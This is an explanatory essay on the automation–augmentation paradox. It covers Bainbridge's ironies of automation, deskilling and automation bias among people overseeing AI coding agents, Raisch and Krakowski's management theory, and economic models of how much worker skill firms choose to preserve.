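# The Automation–Augmentation Paradox in Organisations Deploying AI

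## What the paradox is and the terms needed to discuss it

The automation–augmentation paradox arises when an organisation hands work to AI but still relies on people to direct the AI, check its work and take over when it fails. People stay able to judge work largely by doing similar work themselves, so handing that work to AI takes away some of the practice they need to oversee the AI. Psychologists and engineers described this problem in process plants and cockpits decades ago, and it has returned now that companies use AI to write software and draft medical notes.

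A software team at OpenAI is a nearly pure example of this arrangement. Starting in late August 2025, three engineers, later seven, built an internal product without typing any of its code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding system, Codex, wrote about a million lines in five months, including tests and documentation. The project went through roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes to the code). Engineers may review a change before it goes in, but they don't have to. Other AI reviewers do almost all of the reviewing, and Codex calls in a person only when a decision needs judgement. When the engineers' capacity for quality checks began to limit progress, they gave more of the checking to the AI.

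Lopopolo does not report a failure of the checker, but Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, begin with a similar case. An automated service does most of the detailed checking of a team's software changes. One day the service goes down, or the software changes and the service can no longer check all of it. Company policy says that experienced staff will review the changes instead. What shows that those staff can still recognise the errors?

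In one such outage, on 29 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude models and its coding tool, Claude Code, had errors from 14:00 UTC. Most services had recovered by 14:59, according to Claude Status' *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2026). A team that used Claude Code to both write and review its code could have had neither a writer nor a reviewer for much of that hour. Most teams can wait an hour to make a change, but a team whose own product broke early in the outage would have needed a fix sooner.

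### The basic terms

Automation means that a machine takes over a task, with little or no further human involvement. Augmentation means that a person and a machine work closely together on the same task. Which term applies depends on how broadly the task is defined, so a company's claim that it augments its staff means little unless it names the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Such a session is augmentation if the task is "add this feature", but automation if the task is "write this function".

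An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal without instructions for each one. Its autonomy is how much it does before a person must approve, steer or check it. Codex has a lot of autonomy on the OpenAI team, where it often merges its own changes. Anthropic grants less. An automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change to the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, but a human gives the final approval, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). That approval may involve little scrutiny, since code output per Anthropic engineer had tripled in a year and customers were telling the company that many changes were skimmed rather than read closely.

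Oversight means monitoring, checking, correcting or overriding what an AI system does. How much of it a system needs depends on its capability, which is how good its output is when it works, and its reliability, which is how often it works. People often confuse the two. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which is useful but leaves someone else to find the rest.

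Unaided performance is how well a person does a task without the AI. Verification capacity is the narrower ability to detect a specified error without the automated checker the person normally uses. A programmer might write good code unaided but be poor at spotting a security hole in someone else's.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem. It is about process industries, with examples from the flight deck. In these settings, automatic controls handled normal running and a human operator stood by for everything else. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to the one people would expect.

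She begins with the designer, who considers operators unreliable and wants to remove them from the system. But the designer can remove them only from tasks that he or she knows how to automate. Operators keep the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks for which nobody may have planned any support. Something similar is happening in software operations. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes Claude as superhuman at reading logs during an outage but still weak at distinguishing causes from correlations. Engineers still have to make the diagnosis, which was already the hard part of the work.

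Taking over from an automatic controller requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has spent a long time watching the controller may have become a beginner again. When the readings swing, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged the controls, which makes the fault harder to find. Because something has probably already gone wrong when he takes over, he needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

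Knowledge of the process also fades without use. People retrieve most easily what they use often, and Bainbridge held that this kind of knowledge develops only when people act on it and see what happens, so classroom teaching alone will not supply it. Her concern was for later generations of operators. The first people to monitor an automated plant used to run it by hand, and the plant relies on what they learned then. Later operators will not have that experience. She gave no data on this, and the problem is hard to measure early because an organisation can look safe for years, until the first cohort retires. Most of the engineers who now supervise coding agents are like that first cohort, because they learned their trade by writing code.

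The remaining task is monitoring, but vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, since people can copy out readings without taking them in.

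A worse difficulty is that the company installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, yet asks the operator to confirm that its decisions are correct. He cannot follow its calculations in real time. He can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, and it is unclear what he should base that on if human judgement was inadequate for the job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, raise the same problem with AI agents, which produce intermediate steps faster than a user can meaningfully review them. The parallel is imperfect because a code reviewer, unlike a plant operator, can take a day over a difficult change if the employer allows it.

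Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, so the training has to teach general strategies. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in human training. She acknowledged that the argument is weaker where operators deal with alarms all day, because ordinary work gives them plenty of practice, and where stopping the process is simple and cheap, because the machine can stop it. The problem is greatest in systems that seldom fail and cannot safely stop.

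According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), later evidence from aviation shows that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens cognitive ones, such as diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. That is bad news for software engineers, whose work is almost entirely cognitive. In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, Kalache (2026) predicts that AI will shorten the average incident for on-call engineers, but that complex incidents will take much longer because the engineers will no longer know their systems. He gives no figures to support this prediction, and he is an interested party because his employer, Rootly, has helped build a training simulator for such incidents.

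### Three ways oversight fails

An engineer may approve a faulty change for three different reasons. She may have lost the skill to find the fault, so that she would miss it now even with plenty of time, though she could have found it two years ago. She may still have the skill but not know what the agents did this month or which parts of the system they rebuilt. Or she may have deferred to the automated checker, accepting its pass instead of judging the change herself. Gan and Gan distinguish these three explanations, and much writing on AI oversight would be clearer if it did too.

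Lost awareness, lost skill and deference call for different remedies. Awareness returns fastest. Bainbridge describes operators who arrived in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Some emergencies don't allow time for this. Kalache recounts the loss of TransAsia Airways Flight 235, whose crew misidentified an engine problem and crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. Skill takes longer to restore because it returns only with practice. Deference is the hardest to correct. Research that Gan and Gan cite found it in experts as well as novices, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

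Two tests can roughly separate a reviewer's skill from her reliance on the checker. In the first, she works without the checker after having time to catch up on the system, and her score mostly reflects skill. In the second, the checker is running but misses a planted error, so her score also reflects how much she relies on it. A reviewer who does well on the first test and badly on the second does not need more practice at finding bugs.

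### Names for what goes wrong

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. The most cited example is a contested colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. After doctors in the study began using AI routinely, they found precancerous growths less often when working without it than they had before.

Never-skilling is the failure to learn a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, mention a doctor in the second year of residency training who hands in a flawless AI-generated note and then struggles to explain its reasoning. Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling because the person has no earlier, better performance to compare with.

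Mis-skilling means learning the machine's errors and so acquiring a flawed skill that passes for a real one. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who saw none. The misled students' confidence also stopped reflecting whether they were right. Strictly, an error counts as mis-skilling only if it persists without the explanation, as when a trainee still misreads the same symptom a year later with the AI switched off.

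Automation bias and complacency can affect people whose skills are intact. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag, as when a radiologist misses a shadow she would have seen on her own because the software didn't mark it. Complacency is paying less attention to a system after it has performed well for a long time. For example, an operator stops looking at a controller that has been stable for months, or a developer approves an agent's fortieth request of the day without reading it, which Mitchell and colleagues discuss as "approval fatigue". Prolonged complacency can lead to deskilling, because people who stop checking a system's work no longer practise the skills that checking requires.

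### Two claims with one name

Bainbridge summarised her argument as the paradox that automating a process gives the operator a task that only someone actively controlling the process could do. Her claim is about skill, and it could hold in a plant that automated once and never changed anything again. The management scholars Sebastian Raisch and Sebastian Krakowski use "automation–augmentation paradox" for the claim that automation and augmentation conflict on any one task, yet lead to and depend on each other over time and across tasks. This could be true even if nobody's skill declined, because it concerns how organisations divide work.

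### What kinds of evidence can settle

Bainbridge's reasoning is persuasive, but similar worries about earlier tools have proved wrong. Cognitive offloading, which means using an outside aid to do mental work, is as old as writing. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. Generative AI may be different because it will work out the whole solution, whereas a calculator does only the arithmetic. Margondai and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis with early and limited support.

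Formal economic models can show whether a firm that counts all its costs would still let skills run down, given certain assumptions, but they cannot measure how fast real skills fade. Controlled experiments are the best source of evidence on cause and effect. They can test whether people with AI help learn less, or miss more errors, than similar people without it, though they are usually short. Before-and-after studies can show whether unaided performance fell in real jobs once AI arrived, but researchers cannot be sure what else changed in the meantime.

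Usage records and interviews show how people supervise agents, including how often they step in, but not whether they would have caught an error that did not occur. Surveys show what workers and executives believe is happening to skills. Hiring data are relevant to Bainbridge's point about later generations because they show whether firms still hire the beginners who would become future overseers. Rules show what regulators require, which can be limited. For example, the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people, but does not specify how those people are to stay competent once AI does the routine work. Company cases show what organisations have tried, usually without a comparison group to show whether it worked.

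## The management theory that automation and augmentation lead to each other

The management version of the paradox began as a reply to three popular business books that had told companies to use AI to help their staff, not to replace them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, Raisch and Krakowski (2021) argue that no company can make this choice once and keep to it. When people and a machine share a task, they often learn enough to automate it, and automating it tends to create new shared work on related tasks. The article is a review essay, so it supports its argument with examples rather than new data.

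### The advice they answer

The books were *The Second Machine Age* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2014), *Only Humans Need Apply* (Davenport and Kirby, 2016) and *Human + Machine* (Daugherty and Wilson, 2018). Davenport and Kirby were the bluntest, writing "don't automate, augment" and calling augmentation "the only path to sustainable competitive advantage". Daugherty and Wilson expected companies that focused on automation to make some gains that would then stall. All three books roughly agreed that a machine can take over routine, well-structured tasks, while people and machines should share complex and ambiguous ones.

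Raisch and Krakowski find it hard to refute that, for one task at one moment, a company must either hand the task over to AI or share it with AI. Managers who could lose their jobs prefer sharing, while owners who want savings prefer handing the task over. But the books left out that tasks change over time and that each is part of a longer process.

Management writers still give this advice. De Neve, Hancock and Niederhoffer (2026), in *Why Companies That Choose AI Augmentation Over Automation May Win*, describe chief executives at "a strategic fork in the road", and mention Jack Dorsey's decision to lay off nearly half the staff of his company, Block. Davenport, in *Decades of Fearing Automation but Hoping for Augmentation*, judges his own earlier book correct "at least for a decade", because companies have augmented far more jobs than they have automated away. His point about jobs doesn't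 answer Raisch and Krakowski's argument about tasks, because a recruiter can keep her job for ten years while a machine takes over half of what she used to do.

Krakowski now sounds closer to the books. In Stockholm School of Economics' *How generative AI is reshaping creativity and decision-making*, he calls for a shift from seeing AI as a tool for automation to seeing it as a tool for augmentation. This is compatible with the theory if most companies favour automation too much, and he does think many see AI mainly as a way to cut costs.

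### How joint work turns into automation, and back

Some tasks have rules that people can write down. A company can automate expense claims, for example, by programming in rules such as "if the claim is above this limit, refuse it". Most managerial tasks are harder to automate this way because people can't fully state the rules they follow. An experienced recruiter may be good at spotting who will do well without being able to explain how she does it.

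In that case the recruiter and the machine have to work out the rules together. She gives it past cases with known outcomes, and it looks for patterns that link the cases to their outcomes. She then rejects the patterns that are coincidences or come from overfitting, which means that the machine has learned quirks in its training data along with the real pattern and so will do badly on new cases. The machine then searches again. After enough rounds the model may be robust enough to run without her, and the company can automate the task.

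Raisch and Krakowski give two examples. At JP Morgan Chase, experienced human-resources managers spent a year working with an AI system to find reliable predictors of candidates' job performance at the bank and remove those that were biased or socially unacceptable. The bank then automated candidate assessment. At Symrise, a large fragrance company, an AI system searched a database of 1.7 million fragrances for links between customer groups and combinations of ingredients. The company's master perfumers confirmed some links, rejected others and added their own. After two years, Symrise automated the generation of ideas for new formulas.

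Automation lasts only while conditions stay roughly the same. If the bank starts to need people with advanced data-science skills, its model will help little, because those skills played no role in the employee records it was trained on. The human-resources managers then have to get involved again and work through the new situation with the machine.

This return is the weakest part of the argument about change over time. Both companies moved from joint work to automation, but Raisch and Krakowski only predict a move back and don't report that either company made one. The prediction is reasonable, but it assumes that the managers are still at the bank and still good at assessing candidates, and Bainbridge doubted the same about plant operators.

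### How automating one task changes the tasks beside it

The examples better support the argument across tasks. At Symrise, automating the generation of formulas created joint work for perfumers and the machine before and after that step. Perfumers had to enter each customer's objectives and constraints, and often had to adjust them after seeing the machine's formulas. They then chose a formula by smell, experience and intuition, and used the machine to try different doses of its ingredients, sometimes through hundreds of rounds.

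It is less clear whether the new joint work lasts. The OpenAI engineers who had Codex write their code later handed most of the checking to AI too. Symrise's perfumers have some protection against this because a formula has to smell good to people, but many jobs have no similar protection.

The same use of AI can also automate one person's work and augment another's. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, argue that automating tasks can widen the job prospects of many workers. For example, if AI learns to make a diagnosis that once required a specialist, it automates part of the specialist's job but allows a nurse to treat patients she used to refer. Pieper (2025), in *How AI Helps to Compile Human Intelligence*, studied a radiology department and found that AI augmented specialists and non-specialists in quite different ways. A hospital that reports "augmentation"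 should therefore specify whose work and which task it means.

### What happens to companies that pick one side

Raisch and Krakowski describe one vicious cycle for automation and another for augmentation. A company that favours automation cuts its costs, and its competitors have to do the same to keep up. The experts either lose their jobs or lose their skill at tasks they no longer do. Those who remain grow complacent and feel less responsible for the results. When the company eventually wants to change the automated process, nobody is able to.

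In a company that favours augmentation, joint work takes a lot of expert time, and one team's success is hard to copy in another because so much depends on the people involved. Human biases also persist, so the results are never fully consistent. Many projects fail, and managers who have spent heavily may try to justify the expense by spending more, and the failures continue.

Raisch and Krakowski name no company that went through either cycle, though decades of research on operators supports the automation cycle. The augmentation cycle seems less dangerous than it was, because a company that once had to commit its recruiters' time for a year can now try a general-purpose AI system for a month and cancel it.

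They also tie skill loss to automation, which looks too narrow. Someone who accepts an AI system's draft every morning is nominally working jointly with it, but may get very little practice. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, collected more than 8,000 scenarios of what could go wrong when AI agents enter particular jobs. About a fifth concerned the erosion of workers' skills and oversight, and most of these fell under augmentation. This is weak evidence, because an AI model wrote nearly all of the scenarios. The definitions also skew the result, since La Malfa and colleagues count a task as automated only if no worker takes part in it, which leaves few workers in those scenarios who could lose a skill.

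### The remedy

Raisch and Krakowski want managers to begin by accepting that the tension won't go away. They suggest getting data scientists and business managers to talk to each other, since each group tends to see only one side.

The company should then keep the two uses apart. Symrise leaves people out when it generates formulas, because a machine can search far more combinations without favouring what worked last time. It brings them in to choose and refine. Afterwards the company has to reconnect the two uses, so that the machine's output challenges the perfumers' intuition and their feedback shapes its next search. For this to work, people must remain responsible for the whole process. Raisch and Krakowski cite studies in which people with that responsibility were more vigilant and checked more.

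Making a manager responsible for automated decisions may not be enough, because the tendency to defer to an automated checker is hard to correct. A manager who answers for 500 automated decisions a day also needs time to review some of them.

Unilever, the example with numbers, automated the first assessment of job candidates, had people and AI work together on the final selection, and left people responsible for the whole process. The company reported a 16% rise in the ethnic and gender diversity of new hires and a 90% cut in the time to hire, from four months to two weeks. It also reported saving 70,000 person-days of interviewing and assessment, and £1 million a year. The last two figures work out to about £14 per day saved, far less than a recruiter costs per day, so they probably don't measure the same thing.

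The remedy for staff combines "selective deskilling", letting people lose skills at which machines are better, with "strategic requalification", training them to stay ahead in the skills at which people are still better. The example given is UBS's investment bank, which automated the task of reading and carrying out a client's request to transfer funds. This used to take a banker 45 minutes. The bankers used the time saved to explore trading strategies with a different AI tool, which data scientists helped them learn to use.

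Letting bankers forget how to process a transfer form is fairly safe, but losing a skill is riskier when people need it to check the machine. A perfumer presumably learned to judge formulas partly by inventing them, and Symrise has automated much of the inventing. Raisch and Krakowski don't explain how a company would tell in advance which skills it can safely lose.

None of these cases comes from Raisch and Krakowski's own fieldwork. They took the Symrise case mainly from MIT Technology Review, UBS from the Financial Times, Unilever from Business Insider and JP Morgan Chase from a 2018 piece by Riley. Companies like to tell journalists about projects that worked, and none of the four cases has a comparison group. The cases show that the moves Raisch and Krakowski describe can happen, but not how often or whether they raised performance.

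### Whether the tension lasts

If machines could eventually run a whole managerial process, the alternation between automation and augmentation would end in full automation. Raisch and Krakowski argued that this was impossible for the foreseeable future, citing four limits of machines. AI agents have since changed how far most of those limits apply.

A machine could once do only the task its makers had trained it for. Raisch and Krakowski noted that a system that learned a second task tended to forget the first, so managers had to connect each automated task to the rest of the business. A single general-purpose model now does many kinds of work. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (2025) classified 57% of conversations with Claude, drawn from many occupations, as augmentation and 43% as automation. These figures, from early 2025, are out of date as a measure of how people use AI,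 but they show that one assistant was already doing both. An agent with access to the strategy papers, the budget and the candidates' files can also do much of the work of connecting tasks to the rest of the business.

Raisch and Krakowski also held that machines could only offer options, from which people had to choose. That limit now only partly holds. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that several agents may have planned, debated, revised and verified a piece of work before any person sees it. By then they have made most of the choices. Agents are still limited by a lack of information. Raisch and Krakowski gave the example of judging whether a candidate would fit in with a team, where an agent can't take account of a feud that nobody has told it about.

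Raisch and Krakowski also wrote that machines lacked senses, emotions and social skills. Language models can now write the story that sells a perfume, which they thought only the perfumer could do, but the models still can't smell it. Some candidates will want a person to persuade them to take a job, however well a machine could do it.

The remaining limit was that machines have no purposes of their own and cannot be responsible for anything. Agents now set many of their own intermediate goals, but people still supply the overall aim and must answer for what happens. Better technology doesn't remove this limit, because it was never mainly technical. However, the limit gives the theory only weak support. Raisch and Krakowski say that people can take responsibility only if they keep some involvement and control, but they don't say how much, and a person who approves everything without reading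 it has very little of either.

Most of the technical reasons for claiming that the tension must persist no longer hold. The claim now depends largely on whether companies, customers and regulators want people to keep a role, and they could change their minds. The return to joint work may also be much shorter than it was. A bank that wants to hire data scientists can now tell an agent in one sentence, whereas it once needed months of work on a new model. Someone still has to notice that the bank's needs have changed and judge whether the new shortlist of candidates is any good.

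The tension may also last for another reason. *From Replacement to Orchestration* (2026), a proposal for organising corporate research, argues that more capable agents may increase the need for human judgement, because they can produce more hypotheses and evidence than researchers can evaluate. That seems right as long as people do the evaluating. Raisch and Fomina (2025), in *Combining Human and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly give routine tasks to machines and argue that new problems need people and AI together.

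Tschang and Almirall (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as Augmenting Automation*, had already given a reason to doubt that any such boundary will last. They argued that firms use AI to break work into modules and automate the routine ones. Some of the remaining work stays with people only because AI can't do it yet. On this view, joint work by people and AI is often a stage on the way to automation, which may be irreversible.

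### What later studies found

In the closest test of the theory, *Automation and augmentation*, Isaza and Cepa (2026) followed five robot projects in one chemical company. They found that automating tasks always involved augmenting them too. Employees' workloads and the skills they needed grew while the company was getting the robots to work, then shrank once it had found an arrangement that worked. This supports the idea that joint work leads to automation. But Raisch and Krakowski would expect the need for skill to grow again when conditions change, whereas Isaza and Cepa's model ends with it shrinking. Isaza and Cepa also argue that employees who help decide what to automate continue to feel accountable later, which gives some support to the remedy.

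Einola and Khoreva, in *Best friend or broken tool*, dispute part of the theory. They studied a workplace with two early-stage AI systems, one for automation and one for augmentation. They agree that automation and augmentation depend on each other, but concluded that the two may not be in tension. Their findings also partly contradict the idea that AI deskills people, but early-stage systems are a poor test of this because skills take time to fade.

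Mazurova (2022), in *Hybrid Use of Automation and Augmentation in Introducing AI Applications*, applied the theory outside companies, to a Fujitsu system for judging gymnastics. She interviewed 21 people, including ten judges and five gymnasts. They saw the system's limited understanding as the main obstacle to automation, and the biases of both people and machines as the main obstacle to augmentation. Mazurova concluded that a mixture of the two could work. Her interviewees were describing what they expected of a system that was still new, and the judges had an obvious interest in how much of their work it took over.

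Kumar, Bhattacharyya and Krishnamoorthy (2023), in *Automation-augmentation paradox in organizational artificial intelligence technology deployment capabilities*, surveyed 239 chief technology officers in India. Companies that used more AI reported better business and social results, apparently because AI use went with a greater ability to adapt. A survey of executives about their own companies can't show what caused these results, and it provides little evidence on whether tasks move back and forth between automation and augmentation.

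Other writers have built on the theory without testing it. *The Architecture of AI Transformation* (2025) treats automation and augmentation as dependent on each other and adds a two-by-two framework for managers. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) describes three stages, the last of which is redesigning whole workflows. In this model, a company can be in several stages at once but generally moves forward, without regularly returning to joint work.

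Luis Hillebrand's review, summarised in University of St. Gallen's *Managing with AI* (2025), suggests one reason why automation and augmentation look like opposites. Research on augmentation mostly covers people who can choose whether to use an AI tool, while research on automation mostly covers people managed by an algorithm, such as gig workers, who rarely have a choice. Some of the apparent conflict may therefore come from differences between these two groups of workers.

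### A paradox or an ordinary trade-off

The same facts can be described more simply as a trade-off over time than as a paradox. A company that automates saves money now but may face costs later, when it needs skills that it no longer has. Skipping maintenance on a building involves the same kind of trade-off.

Economists tend to write about automation as a trade-off. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) treats partial automation as the rational choice for a firm when full automation is expensive or unreliable. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), keeping workers engaged costs the firm money today but may preserve skill that the firm needs when the AI fails. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) weighs the immediate gains from automation against later losses of skill.

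Whether the term "paradox" adds anything depends on how it is defined. *Responsible AI* (2026) distinguishes a trade-off, where one looks for the best available mix, from a paradox, where the two sides persistently conflict and depend on each other. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, borrows a stricter test from earlier work on paradox, under which resolving the tension must recreate the conditions that caused it.

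The JP Morgan Chase example fails this test. If the bank has to bring its managers back, it will be because banking changed, and automating the assessment of candidates did not cause that change. The Symrise example meets the test better, because automation itself created the new joint work. Skill loss meets it most clearly, because the decision to automate creates a need for people who can check the machine and also takes away the practice that keeps them able to do so. The word "paradox" therefore suits skill loss, the problem Bainbridge described, better than it suits the main example of the theory that made the word popular in management.

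Weiss advises people who delegate work to take back control regularly and review at least a sample of the output. He assumes the person doing this is already an expert, and says his advice does not directly apply to novices. A company could work out what such reviews cost and decide how many to pay for. That would make the problem a trade-off after all, provided the company can notice the skill fading before it needs that skill.

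## Economic models of how much human skill a firm keeps

Economists model the trade-off between current output and future skill by calculating how much practice a firm would choose to pay for. In most of their models, a firm that foresees the full cost of losing skill still lets some of it decline, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation for deskilling. The models differ on why the firm does this and on whether better AI makes the problem smaller or larger.

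### A gain that turns into a loss

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, follow one worker whose employer decides how heavily she uses AI. Her output p at any moment is

p = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

Here u is AI use, from 0 (none) to 1 (the AI handles the whole task), and S is the worker's current skill, measured by what she produces alone. The first term is the work she does herself. The second is the work she does with AI, where α is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it and β is how much her skill adds. Because of the γ term, each further increase in AI use adds less output than the one before.

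Her skill changes at the rate

dS/dt = κS̄(1 − u) − κS

where S̄ is the skill she would reach by working without AI, and κ is the speed at which skill builds with practice and fades without it. If AI use stays at u, her skill drifts towards S̄(1 − u), so a worker with u at 0.2 ends up with 80% of her potential. The employer also has a discount rate, δ, which is how quickly it stops caring about later output. A rate of 0.1 a year corresponds to a planning horizon of about ten years, and 0.5 to about two.

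In a simple case, α, β, γ and S̄ equal 1 and κ equals 0.3, so skill moves halfway to its new level in about 2.3 years. The worker starts at full skill and produces 1.0 without AI. Initially, each unit of AI use adds one unit of output and eventually removes one unit of skill. Because the skill declines slowly, an employer with a discount rate of 0.1 values the loss at only 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. The employer keeps adding AI until diminishing returns cancel the remaining gain of 0.25, at u = 0.125.

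Output then jumps to about 1.109 but gradually declines, falling below the old level after about seven years and settling at about 0.984. The worker ends up permanently less productive than she was before AI, which Caosun and Aral call steady-state loss. The employer foresaw this and adopted AI anyway, because it valued the higher output in the first seven years more than the small shortfall afterwards.

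| | Employer's discount rate 0.1 | Employer's discount rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Output just after adoption | 1.109 | 1.215 |
| Years until output falls below 1.0 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Skill in the long run | 0.875 | 0.688 |
| Output in the long run | 0.984 | 0.902 |
| Discounted total for a worker with a rate of 0.1 (10 without AI) | 10.16 | 9.80 |

The last row shows whether the deployment is what Caosun and Aral call an augmentation trap, which leaves the worker worse off over her whole career, by her own discounting, than if AI had never arrived. With the patient employer, the deployment is a reasonable bargain that leaves her slightly better off, at 10.16 against 10. With the impatient one, she is worse off, at 9.80. In this example, the deployment becomes a trap when the employer's discount rate exceeds 0.3, a horizon of a little over three years, which is about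 how long many managers stay in a post. A worker who sets her own AI use cannot fall into the trap, because she could choose not to use AI.

A worker can also fall into the trap when her employer is as patient as she is, if her skill has value to her outside this job. A programmer in a city with many employers wants to stay good at programming so that she can move to another firm, and her current firm has no reason to care about that.

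The welfare measure is crude because it treats the worker's output as her income, while most people earn a salary that does not follow their output from year to year. A salaried worker might not feel the fall from 1.109 to 0.984 as it happens, but feel the loss of skill all at once when she applies for another job.

A firm that tracks only output would have trouble noticing any of this, because output rises at first whenever adoption is worthwhile. In the patient case, the figures look good for almost seven years. According to *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026), Bondi and Johnson's similar model also implies that standard productivity measures may overstate AI's long-term benefits because they leave out changes in skill.

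### When full automation is the better choice

The employer ends up in one of five regimes, depending on α and β. The table gives the range of α for each regime at two values of γ, because strongly diminishing returns discourage a firm from automating the whole task. β and S̄ are held at 1, κ at 0.3 and the discount rate at 0.1. The jobs are Caosun and Aral's own illustrations and are not derived from measurements.

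| Regime | α when γ = 1 | α when γ = 0.15 | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | below 0.75 | below 0.75 | Plumbing, complex negotiations |
| Partial use, long-run loss | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.75 to 1.05 | Entry-level financial analysis with AI drafting |
| Full automation, long-run loss | does not occur | 1.05 to 1.15 | Customer service scripting |
| Partial use, long-run gain | 1.25 to 2.75 | does not occur | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI |
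| Full automation, long-run gain | above 2.75 | above 1.15 | Data entry, templated letters |

Full automation drives the worker's skill to zero, after which output is α − γ. In the long run, it therefore beats working without AI when α − γ is greater than S̄, the worker's output at her best. A firm may automate even when α − γ is below S̄. If γ is 0.15 and α is 1.1, for example, the AI alone will eventually produce 0.95, less than the 1.0 the worker produced before. The firm automates anyway because her skill raises the combined system's output for years while it fades.

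When β is above 1, AI is more valuable when skilled workers use it, so experts use it most. If they lose skill, they use it less and the skill recovers. When β is below 1, AI helps beginners most, so they use it heavily, learn little and come to need it more. Caosun and Aral show that people with the same tool and the same potential can then end up with permanently different skill levels. In their example, where potential skill is 5, workers who start below about 1.67 lose all their skill while the rest reach 5. That cut-off seems too high, because it matches what the equations give for an employer who ignores future skill completely. An employer who valued future skill would use less AI, and fewer workers would lose their skill.

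An employer can change α and β by how it organises the work. If law associates draft their own analysis before they see the AI's version, the AI saves the firm less time, but the quality of the final document depends more on the associates' judgement. A manager with quarterly targets has little reason to choose that arrangement.

In these equations, the AI never breaks down, so a firm that has fully automated a task never needs a person to take it over again. The model therefore explains productivity well but is a poor account of oversight.

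### Skill as a fallback

*Managing the Human Fallback*, by Singh, Ghosh and Dai, focuses on AI failures. In its two-period model, the AI outperforms the worker whenever it functions, but with some probability it fails and she has to do the task alone. The firm chooses her engagement, meaning how much of the work passes through her. More engagement reduces output now but makes her a better backup later.

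A firm that expects to keep its workers responds differently to improvements in AI capability and reliability. If next year's AI will be more capable, output will be higher when the AI works. A worker's skill doesn't matter at those times, so the firm has no reason to change how much she practises now. If next year's AI will be more reliable, the firm will need her skill less often, so it cuts her practice now. To predict how a better coding agent will affect workers' practice, one therefore needs to know whether it writes better code or breaks down less often.

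Greater reliability also increases the practice she needs, because in this model she learns from failures. Let f be the probability that the AI fails, L the speed of learning and E the speed of erosion. The share of work that must pass through her just to keep her skill level is

E / (E + L × f)

With illustrative speeds of 0.5 for learning and 0.3 for erosion, that share is 57% if the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. So a firm that keeps a backup for a very reliable system has to give up nearly all of the system's benefit.

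Two related papers use the same rule. *Three Ceilings* (2026) examines its long-run consequences and finds that the optimal policy is either to give people just over the minimum practice or to abandon their skill altogether. *The Institutional Window* (2026) applies the rule to particular occupations. It concludes that, to preserve its radiologists' unaided skill, a radiology department would have to let them read more than nine in ten cases without decisive input from AI.

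The radiology figure should not be used as practical guidance, because it assumes that people learn only when the AI fails. *The Institutional Window* also considers the case where checking a correct answer teaches something, and correctly notes that the required share still rises with reliability unless checking a correct answer teaches as much as diagnosing a failure. But the rise can be much smaller. If checking a correct answer teaches half as much, the same illustrative speeds give a required share of 52% when the AI fails 10% of the time and 54% when it fails 1% of the time, so the "paradox" remains but is too small to matter much.

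### How the threat of leaving changes who gets to practise

A firm whose workers cannot leave gives the most practice to the least skilled, because they have the most to learn. Pay also rises steeply with skill, so bringing a weak worker up to an adequate level costs less than making a good one excellent. The firm therefore gives workers only enough practice to make them an adequate backup.

*Managing the Human Fallback* then adds a second, identical firm. Both pay the same market wage, as firms with rigid salary bands roughly do, so they compete through the skills that their jobs build. The firms shift their focus towards workers just below the AI's level. Involving these workers reduces output only slightly, because they are almost as good as the AI, and extra skill is worth most to them because of how steeply pay rises with skill. The beginners whom the first firm trained most when it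 had no competitor may now get no training.

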